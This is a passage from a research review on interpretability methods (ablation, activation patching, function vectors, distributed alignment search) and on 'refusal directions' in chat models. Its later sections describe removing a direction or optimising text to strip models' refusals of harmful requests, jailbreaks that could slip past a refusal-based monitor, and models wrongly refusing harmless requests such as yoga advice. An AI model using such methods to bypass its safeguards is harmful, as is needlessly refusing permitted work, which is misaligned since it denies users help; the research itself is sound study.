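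McGrath and colleagues gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. They compared a layer's direct effect, which is its own contribution to the answer's logit, with its total effect, which is the change in the logit when the rest of the model can respond to the ablation. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablating a layer also removes an input to later layers. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that contributed 1 to the logit would lower the logit by only about 0.3.

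Rushing and Nanda narrowed the question to single heads and widened it to ordinary text. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3. The measurements covered the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the model predicted the correct token more strongly without the head. Because of this variation, no fixed correction can turn an ablation result into a head's true contribution.

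Some of this repair comes from rescaling, without any other component taking over. Before computing the logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect.

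Another part of the compensation comes from neurons that oppose the head. Suppose a head raises a logit by 1, and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3, which makes it look as though something has replaced the head. In one Llama model, a single neuron often made up for at least a tenth of a head's direct effect in this way.

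Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what researchers call self-repair is present before any ablation. They weakened a signal in steps instead of removing it all at once. The contribution of a component that switches on only when the signal is lost should stay flat and then jump, while that of one that always responds to the signal should change steadily. In four models judging whether statements were true, 68 of the 81 later components they tested changed steadily, and 52 of these contributed more as the signal weakened. Seven of the ten heads the method could test in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit did the same.

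Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components for their connection to words for truth and falsity, so they were not a random sample. Still, the result weakens the idea of a backup component that becomes active only when another fails. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports a related finding in undamaged models. In five of seven model families, each layer partly reversed what the previous layer had written, and reversed more when that layer had written more. Ablating a layer in such a model would also remove the next layer's correction of it. GPT-2 was one of the exceptions, so this can't explain the name-mover results.

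### How the kind of ablation changes the result

If a component responds in proportion to the signal it receives, then the result of an ablation depends on how much of the signal is left. A zero, an average and an output from another sentence can each leave a different amount. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how far such choices affect the 87% faithfulness of the indirect-object circuit. They kept the circuit the same and varied the way they removed everything else:

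- Ablating the connections between components, instead of the components' whole outputs, gave substantially higher scores.
- Using outputs from individual three-name sentences, instead of an average, gave lower scores.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only outside the positions the circuit specifies, also gave lower scores.

Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning the circuit favored the correct name more strongly than the full model did. Others scored below 0%, meaning the circuit favored the wrong name. The version that best matched Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which ablated connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%.

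Even with a single method, scores varied widely between sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. This is partly because the score divides by the full model's logit difference, which makes it unstable when that difference is close to zero. But the variation also means that the circuit does much better or much worse than the model on some sentences, which the 87% average doesn't show.

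Miller and colleagues think each kind of ablation defines a slightly different task, so no single kind is always right. They illustrate this with a tiny transformer built from a known program, which calculates what fraction of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that information with zeros breaks the program, while replacing it with the same information from another input changes nothing, so the connection can correctly be called necessary or unnecessary depending on the ablation.

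The same applies to the name movers. The three-name average preserves the information that a name should come next, so the resulting circuit explains how the model chooses between names. A circuit found by zero ablation would also have to include whatever makes the model write a name at all.

Patching results depend on similar choices. Zhang and Nanda altered the sentence, then restored one head at a time to its original output. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they altered only the second "John", they detected only one of the three name movers by logit difference. When they altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead, nearly all their methods detected all three. Altering the second "John" changes which name the model should choose, while altering the earlier names changes which names it can copy. A researcher who had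 tried only the first version could have concluded that two of the three heads were unimportant.

The results also depended on how the second "John" was altered. Replacing it with "Mary" produces another normal sentence, in which the answer is "John", and the name movers worked as usual with the names swapped. Adding random noise to the vector for the second "John" disrupted the name movers. On clean sentences they gave 0.58 of their attention to the correct name, but with noise they gave 0.26 to "Mary" and 0.21 to "John". Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered all of the logit difference after the replacement, but only about half after the noise. Noise even made a head that normally helps detect repeated names appear harmful.

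### When removal does too much damage

Ablation can also exaggerate a component's role. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small still did well on the task after losing any one of its MLPs except the first. That MLP is far more necessary than the name movers, but labeling it as name-related would be wrong because, as Zhang and Nanda note, it strongly affects GPT-2's output whatever the task. Ablating it on a control task would reveal this general effect.

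It is harder to detect a component whose sudden loss disrupts the parts that perform the task. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, studied this problem in the songbirds that Hu and colleagues describe. The birds' songs suffered when a brain area called Nif was suddenly silenced, but recovered after permanent damage to it. They found that silencing Nif immediately disturbed HVC, another song area that receives signals from Nif. In birds with permanent damage, this disturbance cleared up within days, as the songs recovered. They saw the same contrast in rats, whose learned movements suffered when the motor cortex was briefly silenced but recovered after permanent damage.

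Ablating part of a language model resembles temporary silencing, because the weights stay fixed and later components cannot adapt. A large drop in performance may therefore mean only that the later components need inputs in their usual range. Replacing the part's output with its average instead of zero reduces this risk, and Rushing and Nanda also suggest holding the final rescaling step fixed during an ablation. Neither precaution removes the problem, because the ablation may still leave a combination of activations that no real text would produce.

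Permanent damage is also an imperfect test. *Methods matter*, a review of lesion experiments, describes two brain areas that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Destroying either one causes only a temporary impairment, while destroying both causes a lasting one. Here, recovery means that the other area can do the same job, as with the backup name movers. In the songbirds, the evidence from HVC pointed to a different explanation for recovery.

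Hu and colleagues recommend working out in advance what a proposed function predicts, including which later quantities should change and which should not. Wang and colleagues' experiment with reversed signals comes close to this. If the heads copy whichever name they attend to, reversing the signals should make the model favour "John" about as strongly as it had favoured "Mary", and it did. General damage to the model would instead have pushed the logit difference towards zero.

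## Evidence from moving an activation into another prompt

Removing a component shows whether the model needs it, but many kinds of damage can cause similar errors. Moving the component's activation into a different prompt tests a more specific prediction. If a head carries the instruction "add", inserting its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The model should then answer 13 when asked for 9 − 4, which general damage would be unlikely to produce. The position and name signals in the indirect-object circuit passed a test of this kind, because reversing them made GPT-2 choose "John".

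### Function vectors

The best-known success comes from Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. Their prompts give pairs such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", followed by a new word, and never name the task. They extracted a vector for the task and moved it in four steps:

1. For each attention head, average its output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate the task.
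2. Insert one head's average at a time into prompts whose example answers are shuffled, and measure how much this raises the probability of the correct answer.
3. Average these effects over many tasks and select the heads with the largest, which were 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. The sum of their average outputs on one task is that task's function vector.
4. Add the vector to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

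Averaging removes most of what differs between the prompts, such as the particular words, and keeps what they share. These are the average accuracies on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French:

| Model | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added | No examples | No examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
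| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

The scores count only questions that the model answers correctly after ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector can trigger. The choice of heads mattered. When Todd and colleagues added an average of the whole residual stream instead, GPT-J scored only 9.5% without examples.

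The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the word's antonym 0.3% of the time without the antonym vector and 67.7% of the time with it. With the vector, it still gave the antonym 52.7% of the time when the sentence ended with "a synonym for".

A vector for capital cities does more than raise the logits of all capitals. It does promote "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" when decoded directly into the vocabulary, but Todd and colleagues found that this doesn't explain its full effect. They built substitute vectors that matched only the 100 tokens each original promoted most, and accuracy fell from 83.2% to 58.1% for capitals and from 48.2% to 4.8% for antonyms. The original vectors also lost most of their effect when added in late layers, where few components remain to respond. The heads therefore seem to specify which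 task to do, and later components do it. "Antonym vector" is a fair name for a vector that triggers the production of antonyms, even though it doesn't compute them.

Even that name may be too narrow or too broad. The French vector came from translations of single words, yet it sometimes made GPT-J continue the whole sentence in French. Some vectors can also be combined:

capital of the last country = last item + capital of the first country − first item

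Here each term is the vector for one task on a list of countries. With the combined vector, GPT-J named the last country's capital 60% of the time, compared with 32% after ten examples. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last word into French, which GPT-J did correctly 6% of the time with the combined vector and 45% after examples. Choosing an item and transforming it may be separable in only some vectors.

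*Causality ≠ Invariance* reports that vectors for the same concept are nearly orthogonal when they come from different input formats. Yet Todd and colleagues' vectors still worked in 20 other prompt templates, with an average accuracy of 40.0% on prompts without examples. Both findings can hold if several different vectors trigger the same task, in which case a function vector would be enough to start the task without being the model's only representation of it. The heads that supply the vectors attend mainly to the answers in the examples, much as induction heads would, although Yin and Steinhardt found that the two groups of heads are mostly distinct.

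### Moving a rule without its answer

A transplanted activation can also carry the answer to the prompt it came from. If so, the model's output would change as predicted even though no task had moved. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, designed prompts for which these two explanations predict different outputs. They showed Llama 3 70B two groups of three random tokens that followed a rule, then the first two tokens of a third group. With ordinary words, a pair of prompts would look like this:

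| | Examples | To complete | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target (third matches first) | cat dog cat, sun pen sun | map key | map |
| Source (third matches second) | dog cat cat, pen sun sun | key map | map |

The correct answer to both prompts is "map". If the patch carries the source's answer, the model should still complete the target with "map". If it carries the source's rule, the model should write "key", which is wrong for both prompts.

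Patching certain heads in the early and middle layers shifted the logits towards "key". A second set of prompts kept the rule the same and swapped the tokens, and for these prompts the heads that affected the output when patched were in later layers. This is good evidence that the earlier heads carry information about the rule separately from the tokens. Yang and colleagues call the middle group "symbolic induction heads", but this test isn't enough to justify the name. The task has only two rules, and a signal that distinguishes them need not be a symbol that the model could use in other rules.

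### A stress test with matched controls

Philip Quirke's *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* asks whether heads that pass the usual tests also pass this one. The study covers three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. The prompts ask for simple arithmetic, comparisons of numbers, properties of digits, the order of dates, or clock times. Quirke tested the heads in four stages:

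1. Necessity. Removing the heads should damage one type of prompt more than any other.
2. Readable information. A simple probe should be able to tell from their activations what the prompt asks for.
3. Repair in the same prompt. After an ablation, restoring a head's original activation should undo the damage. Restoring it only in the prompt, or only in the answer, shows where the model needs it.
4. Transfer. The activation should make a different prompt produce the answer that the source's operation would give, and should do so more than matched controls.

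Each control replaces the transplant with one that should not transfer the operation:

| Control | What the researcher inserts | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | Activation from a differently worded prompt that asks for the target's own operation | Any change of context has this effect |
| Same answer | Activation from a prompt with the same answer but a different operation | The patch carries an answer |
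| Same prompt | The target's own activation | Patching itself disturbs the model |
| Random | A random change of matched size | Any change this large has the effect |

Qwen's heads for time arithmetic, including the mistaken "addition head" described earlier, looked like good candidates for a functional label. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875 nats, which divides its probability by about 6.5. The largest drop on any other type of prompt was 0.486 nats. When Quirke removed only the leading head, restoring its activation in the prompt undid 82% of the damage, while restoring it only in the answer undid 6%. A researcher could easily have concluded that this head reads the prompt and selects addition or subtraction.

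Moving the head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the source's answer by 1.209 nats, more than tripling its probability. The same-computation control raised it by 1.338 nats, so the increase is not evidence of a successful transfer. The patch also raised the probability of other candidate answers, including impossible times, so it had moved general information about the prompt. This explanation is more plausible because the head is in the model's first layer, where it has access to little more than the individual tokens.

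None of the other heads tested passed either. Two Llama heads for comparing numbers repaired 0.95 and 1.04 of the damage in their own prompts, but transplanting their activations lowered the source answer's log-probability by 0.21 and 0.02 nats. A Mistral head for dates repaired 1.02 of its damage, but transplanting its activation raised the source answer's log-probability by only 0.001 nats. Qwen's leading arithmetic head failed at an earlier stage, because restoring it in the prompt repaired only 0.02 of the damage. That head mattered while the model was producing the answer, which does not fit a role in choosing the operation.

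A head could still carry an operation despite these failures. The full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, each type had just 25 items, and the earlier transfer results lack complete estimates of uncertainty. The main tests also left out MLPs and larger groups of heads.

It is harder to know whether the method could have detected a portable operation. In one positive control, Quirke added a function vector to Qwen. This raised success on a comparison task from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task open, but success stayed at zero when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison. A second control used tiny transformers trained to add and subtract. One of three training runs produced a compact state that could override the stated operation, succeeding at a rate of 0.94, compared with 0.33 for the strongest random control. The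 other two runs did not form such a state, so they could not test the method.

Quirke's results are compatible with those of Todd and colleagues, who averaged function vectors over many prompts and mostly inserted them into prompts that did not specify a competing task. Quirke moved activations from single prompts, including their incidental content, into prompts that explicitly asked for something else. A model might follow those instructions even if the transplanted activation carried an operation. Quirke's study does show that necessity, readable information and repair can be present without evidence of transfer.

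### How a patch can open an unused pathway

Successful transplants can mislead too. A head's whole output contains much besides the operation of interest, so researchers often patch only one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone:

patched activation = target + (source · *v* − target · *v*) × *v*

Here *v* is a direction of length 1. Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts *v* until the patch changes the model's answers as intended. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this search can find a direction the model does not normally use.

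Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 1 in the source prompt and −1 in the target, but no later component reads it, so patching it has no effect. The second is 0 in both prompts, so patching it also has no effect, even though later components would change the answer if it rose to 1.

Now patch along the diagonal between them, *v* = (0.71, 0.71). The source and target differ by 1.41 along this direction, so the patch adds 1.41 × *v*, or (1, 1):

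(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second number is now 1, a value it never has on normal prompts, and the answer changes. The patch has activated a normally dormant pathway in the model by using a difference that doesn't normally affect its output. The changed answer therefore doesn't show that the model carries the answer along the diagonal.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small's indirect-object task. They searched for a direction that represents whether the correct name comes first or second, and tried to make the model choose the other name. They ran one search in an MLP layer that contributes little to the task and another in the residual stream just after it, where this information travels to the name-mover heads.

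| Patch | MLP: fall in logit difference | Residual stream: fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, unread part removed | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

A fall of more than 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that does not affect the layer's output. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the original answer. In the residual stream, the effect remained both when they removed part of the direction and when they patched the whole stream. Every part of the stream affects at least one later component, so there they removed the part that the name-mover heads do not use to direct their attention.

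Makelov and colleagues expect such misleading directions to be common. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the stream, which leaves at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity with no effect on the output. Some of that activity will differ between almost any two kinds of prompt. They found an effective direction even after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so its existence cannot show what the layer learned. They got similar results when changing GPT-2 XL's answers to factual questions. A patch can therefore make a model say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome without showing where the model stores the fact.

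### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Several of the researchers who developed DAS objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). Their first objection concerns the removal test. Makelov and colleagues had illustrated the problem with a toy network that turns an input *x* into three numbers, (*x*, 0, *x*), and outputs twice the second plus the third. Since the second number is always 0, the output normally depends only on the third. To make an input of 1 behave like an input of 5, one can patch the third number, giving (1, 0, 5), or patch along the diagonal of the first two, giving (3, 2, 1). Both produce an output of 5, but only the first uses the network's normal pathway.

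Wu and colleagues applied the removal test to the third number. Part of that direction also lies in the space that doesn't affect the output, and removing this part left the patch with only 20% of its effect. By this test, the genuine pathway would count as an illusion.

The 20% figure depends on leaving the remaining direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling it to length 1 would increase the loss, but in this network rescaling removes the loss. The patched activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8, or 5. However, after rescaling, the diagonal direction also passes, and the test should reject it. Without rescaling, the genuine direction keeps 20% of its effect and the diagonal keeps 40%. The removal test fails to identify the normal pathway with or without rescaling, so Wu and colleagues are right that it is not enough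 on its own.

Their second objection is that the MLP patch had little effect. It made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a logit difference can fall by half while the model's probabilities hardly change, for example from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, so a 46.7% fall is about 1.6, which is substantial for one component. Makelov and colleagues add that three contributions of that size would reliably change the answer.

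The objection to the factual experiments is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues argue that many directions could make the model give the source prompt's answer under those conditions, and that few would generalise. The name experiment does not have this weakness, because it was tested on new names, objects and sentence templates.

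Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about the geometry of the network's representations, and see no reason why a genuine representation can't lie partly in space that later weights ignore. Makelov and colleagues concede that an MLP could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that patching one direction would separate them. But they think this is unlikely to happen in layer after layer, especially since random weights also produce the effect.

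The two groups agree on much of the evidence. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues made GPT-2 choose the other name about 70% of the time by patching the residual stream, but only 4% of the time by patching the MLP. Makelov and colleagues have the better case about what this MLP layer does in normal operation. The failed patch of the whole MLP and the result with random weights are both evidence against a "name-position direction" in that layer, and neither depends on the removal test.

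### Planted pathways

How often this happens in practice is still uncertain. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions produce activations unlike those from real inputs. Even mixing two normal activations can do this. If normal activations fill a circle, combining the horizontal position of one point on its edge with the vertical position of another can give a point 1.41 times as far from the centre as the edge is. Such an activation is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate pathways that the model does not otherwise use.

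*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested whether DAS would exploit such pathways by planting them in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The planted pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which patches had depended on them. On a task of choosing "he" or "she", DAS achieved 81% to 100% of its successes through the planted pathway for three of the four kinds, but relied much less on the fourth kind, in which every neuron stayed within its normal range. Checking whether the patched activation looked normal did not expose the misleading successes on this task, because their activations were closer to normal than those of the genuine successes by two common measures of distance.

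Liu and Chen also looked for natural cases in unmodified models by testing whether successful patches depended on neurons activating outside their normal range. At most 0.8% of standard patches depended on them. They then made DAS avoid both the main direction it had found for a task and the largest component of variation in the activations. In Pythia-6.9B, DAS still succeeded 2,232 times, and none of these successes depended on abnormal neuron activity. This supports Wu and colleagues' view that genuine information can extend over many directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, 49 of 154 such successes in choosing between singular and plural verbs depended on abnormal activity.

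The Qwen cases are only candidates, since nobody knows the model's true mechanism. The low rates elsewhere are also inconclusive, because the check detected at most 2.6% of planted successes in which each neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual.

Grant and colleagues emphasise that whether an unusual pathway matters depends on the claim. Such a pathway is acceptable if the goal of adding a refusal direction is only to make a model refuse, but it would undermine the claim that the model itself uses that direction to decide whether to refuse.

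## Evidence from removing and adding a direction: refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reported that one direction in the residual stream controls this behaviour. Removing the direction made models stop refusing many harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Later studies have mostly confirmed that such directions control refusal, but they have found more than one and disagree about what each represents.

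### Testing in both directions

Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless requests through a model and subtracted one average from the other:

refusal direction = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

The refusal direction depends on the layer and token position used to compute it, so each model has many candidates. The researchers tested these on a separate set of requests and chose the one that best stopped refusals when removed, caused them when added, and otherwise left the model's behaviour unchanged. They did this for 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

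The models normally refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. Removing the direction lowered the refusal rate, and a separate classifier labeled many of the resulting answers unsafe. Adding the direction made the models refuse ordinary requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

To check for side effects, the researchers gave the models standard tests before and after removal. These are the scores for the largest model in each family:

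| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7, 51.8 | 32.0, 31.3 | 47.1, 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9, 73.5 | 65.0, 65.5 | 55.4, 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0, 63.1 | 53.0, 54.5 | 52.8, 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9, 79.8 | 91.2, 90.8 | 61.8, 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2, 76.5 | 75.5, 76.3 | 56.4, 55.0 |

Knowledge and mathematics scores barely changed, which is good evidence that the effect is specific to refusal. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell every time. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions on conspiracies and stereotypes resemble requests that models refuse, so part of the drop may come from the change in refusal.

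The effect of removing the direction also varied between models. On a second set of 159 harmful requests, Qwen 72B gave harmful answers to 78.0% after the removal, compared with only 4.4% for Llama 2 70B. Both models were tested with their default system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Llama 2's prompt includes safety guidelines, which may have preserved many of its refusals. How necessary the direction is for refusal therefore depends on the context in which researchers measure it.

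### What the two halves rule out

Removal alone would be weak evidence, because general damage to a model could also make it write "I'm sorry" less often. But such damage would not make it refuse a question about yoga, as adding the direction does. Addition alone would also be weak evidence, because the added vector might activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, as in the patches of Makelov and colleagues. In that case, removing the direction from ordinary activations should have little effect on refusals.

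Removing a direction and adding one both need matched controls. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), three random directions of matched size left at least 29 of 30 refusals in place at moderate strength. At a much greater strength, larger than the activation, one of the three turned 16 of the 30 refusals into wrong answers. A large enough change can therefore affect refusal even in a random direction.

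Passing the two-way test does not show that the direction is unique. Arditi and colleagues selected the candidate that best turned refusal on and off, but other directions may also control it.

The experiments also leave open what the direction represents. A direction that represented "this request is harmful" would pass both the removal and addition tests if the model refuses whatever it represents as harmful, just as blowing smoke into a smoke detector sets off the alarm and clearing the smoke stops it. How the researchers computed the direction doesn't settle this, because the harmful requests were also the ones the models refused. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and describe "refusal direction" as a functional description of something that might represent harm or danger.

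The third question is whether the model itself uses the direction in the way the experimenters do. They had some observational evidence on this from Qwen 1.8B. They took a string of text that stops the model from refusing when it follows a harmful request, and compared it with random strings of the same length. Activity along the direction stayed high with the random strings but fell to about the level for harmless requests with the effective string. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the added string. So the direction's activity fell along with refusal even though nobody had edited the model, but the experimenters tested only one such string on one small model.

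### Cones and independent directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for other directions by optimising them to pass both the removal and addition tests while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA when intact, 52.8 with the original kind of direction removed and 56.7 with the optimised one removed. Across seven models, the drop in score was about 40% smaller on average with the optimised directions. A good part of the original drop therefore came from removing information that refusal does not need.

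Wollschläger and colleagues then searched for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. They looked for cones, which contain every combination of a few basis directions in non-negative amounts:

direction = λ₁*b*₁ + λ₂*b*₂ + … + λₙ*b*ₙ, where every λ is at least 0

With two basis directions, *b*₁ + *b*₂ and 3*b*₁ + *b*₂ are both in the cone, but *b*₁ − *b*₂ is not. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. But as they added dimensions, the worst of the 256 directions they sampled from each cone became much less effective, especially in the smaller Qwen models.

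A cone alone does not show that a model has several mechanisms of refusal. Suppose later layers respond to one direction, *u*, and five basis directions at right angles to each other all overlap with it equally. Adding any of them would then add some of *u* and could cause refusal. The effect of removing a direction is harder to explain this way. Each basis direction could have a cosine similarity to *u* of at most 0.45 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle), so removing one would leave at least 80% of the signal along *u*. Refusals should then mostly continue, unless a small loss is enough to change the model's decision.

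Right angles are also a poor test of independence in a network with many layers, because a later layer can compute its activity along one direction from earlier activity along another. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised a refusal direction at right angles to the original one, but removing either direction still weakened activity along the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter test, representational independence. Two directions pass if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged in every layer.

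Several directions approximately met this standard and controlled refusal far better than random ones, although each was less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing several of them together ended more refusals than removing one, but removing several versions of the original direction, taken from different layers, did not. This difference is better evidence of separate mechanisms than the cones are.

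It is less clear whether the model normally uses all these mechanisms, since the search could have found dormant pathways. As a check, Wollschläger and colleagues optimised text to suppress one of the independent directions. The text suppressed it, and the model complied with 36% of the harmful requests. This shows that input text can affect this direction, but not whether the direction matters on ordinary requests. The search may also have missed mechanisms, because it was guided by example refusals and answers from models steered with the original direction.

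### Harmful, or about to refuse

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by studying cases where only one was present because the model mistakenly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The researchers compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the markers that the chat format adds after the request.

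| Request | Most similar at the end of the request | Most similar at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | Refused harmful requests | Accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | Accepted harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

Zhao and colleagues found that a model's activations at the end of a request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those a few tokens later clustered by whether the model was about to refuse. They took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

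Adding either direction causes refusals, so the two-way test can't distinguish between them. A further experiment made them predict different answers. It described a request and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Zhao and colleagues illustrate the results with two requests:

| Request | Change to the model | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
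| Make a cake | Harmfulness direction added | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Refusal direction added | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Harmfulness direction reversed | No |
| Make a bomb | Refusal direction added | No |

The researchers conclude from the cake example that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgement of harm. That result is ambiguous, since the direction might just promote the word "No". The bomb example is more informative because adding the direction changed the answer to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" even more likely.

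"Refusal" may not be the right word for what this direction does. A reader of the authors' summary on the forum LessWrong objected that answering "No" to a question is not declining to answer it. The authors agreed that the direction's effect may be shallow. They suggested that it makes the model produce words of refusal, whose meaning depends on context, and left open whether models represent the idea of declining at all.

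The harm and refusal directions are also distinct in other models, to varying degrees. In the multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), the change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the harm direction in every layer. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the two directions separate only in certain layers.

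The choice of token position can matter even more. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. When both directions were taken from the end of the request, their similarity was 0.977, because nearly the same examples defined them. When the refusal direction was taken from a later position, the similarity was 0.16. A researcher who looked only at the end of the request could easily have concluded that the model does not distinguish harm from refusal.

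The evidence that the harmfulness direction changes judgements is less consistent. Reblitz-Richardson found that adding it reversed 33% of Qwen 2.5 14B's answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding it reversed 23% of answers at first, but none in a repeat that included a random direction of the same size as a control.

Refusing is also separate from the ability to write harmful text. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that pruning the weights behind harmful text left refusal intact, and that impairing refusal did not remove the ability to write such text. The refusal direction thus seems to control whether the model uses that ability. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals, lower the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful, so a monitor that used the refusal direction to detect harm could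 miss them.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not harmful, such as questions that lack necessary details or ask about a body the model doesn't have. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, crime, professional advice, incomplete questions and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and policy tended to be more similar to each other than to those for missing information or abilities.

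The researchers then added or removed each direction in three models. For the addition tests, they balanced the prompts so that an unmodified model refused half of the requests it should refuse and half of those it should answer. The table shows some results for Llama 3 8B. The last column is the share of existing refusals that ended when they removed the direction.

| Source of the direction | Added: refuses when it should | Added: refuses when it should answer | Removed: refusals ended |
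|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 99% | 100% | 14.1% |
| Hate speech | 100% | 100% | 19.1% |
| Unsupported requests | 92% | 90% | 14.5% |
| Incomplete requests | 65% | 70% | 17.6% |
| Mixture of all 11 categories | Not reported | Not reported | 69.5% |

Adding almost any of the directions made the model refuse nearly everything. Joad and colleagues describe them as a single control knob, because extra refusals of harmful requests always came with extra refusals of harmless ones. The table exaggerates how similar the directions are, since refusal rates close to 100% leave little room for difference. But the researchers found a similar trade-off at lower strengths, although the directions from non-safety categories took effect more gradually. A clear exception was the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen 7B, which left both refusal rates at about 50%.

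Removal gave different results. Removing any single direction ended at most 40% of the refusals in Llama and 15% in Gemma, while removing the mixture ended 70% and 81%. In tests on separate categories, removing the general safety direction largely eliminated safety refusals, but on the pooled requests it ended only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals, which is hard to reconcile with the other results.

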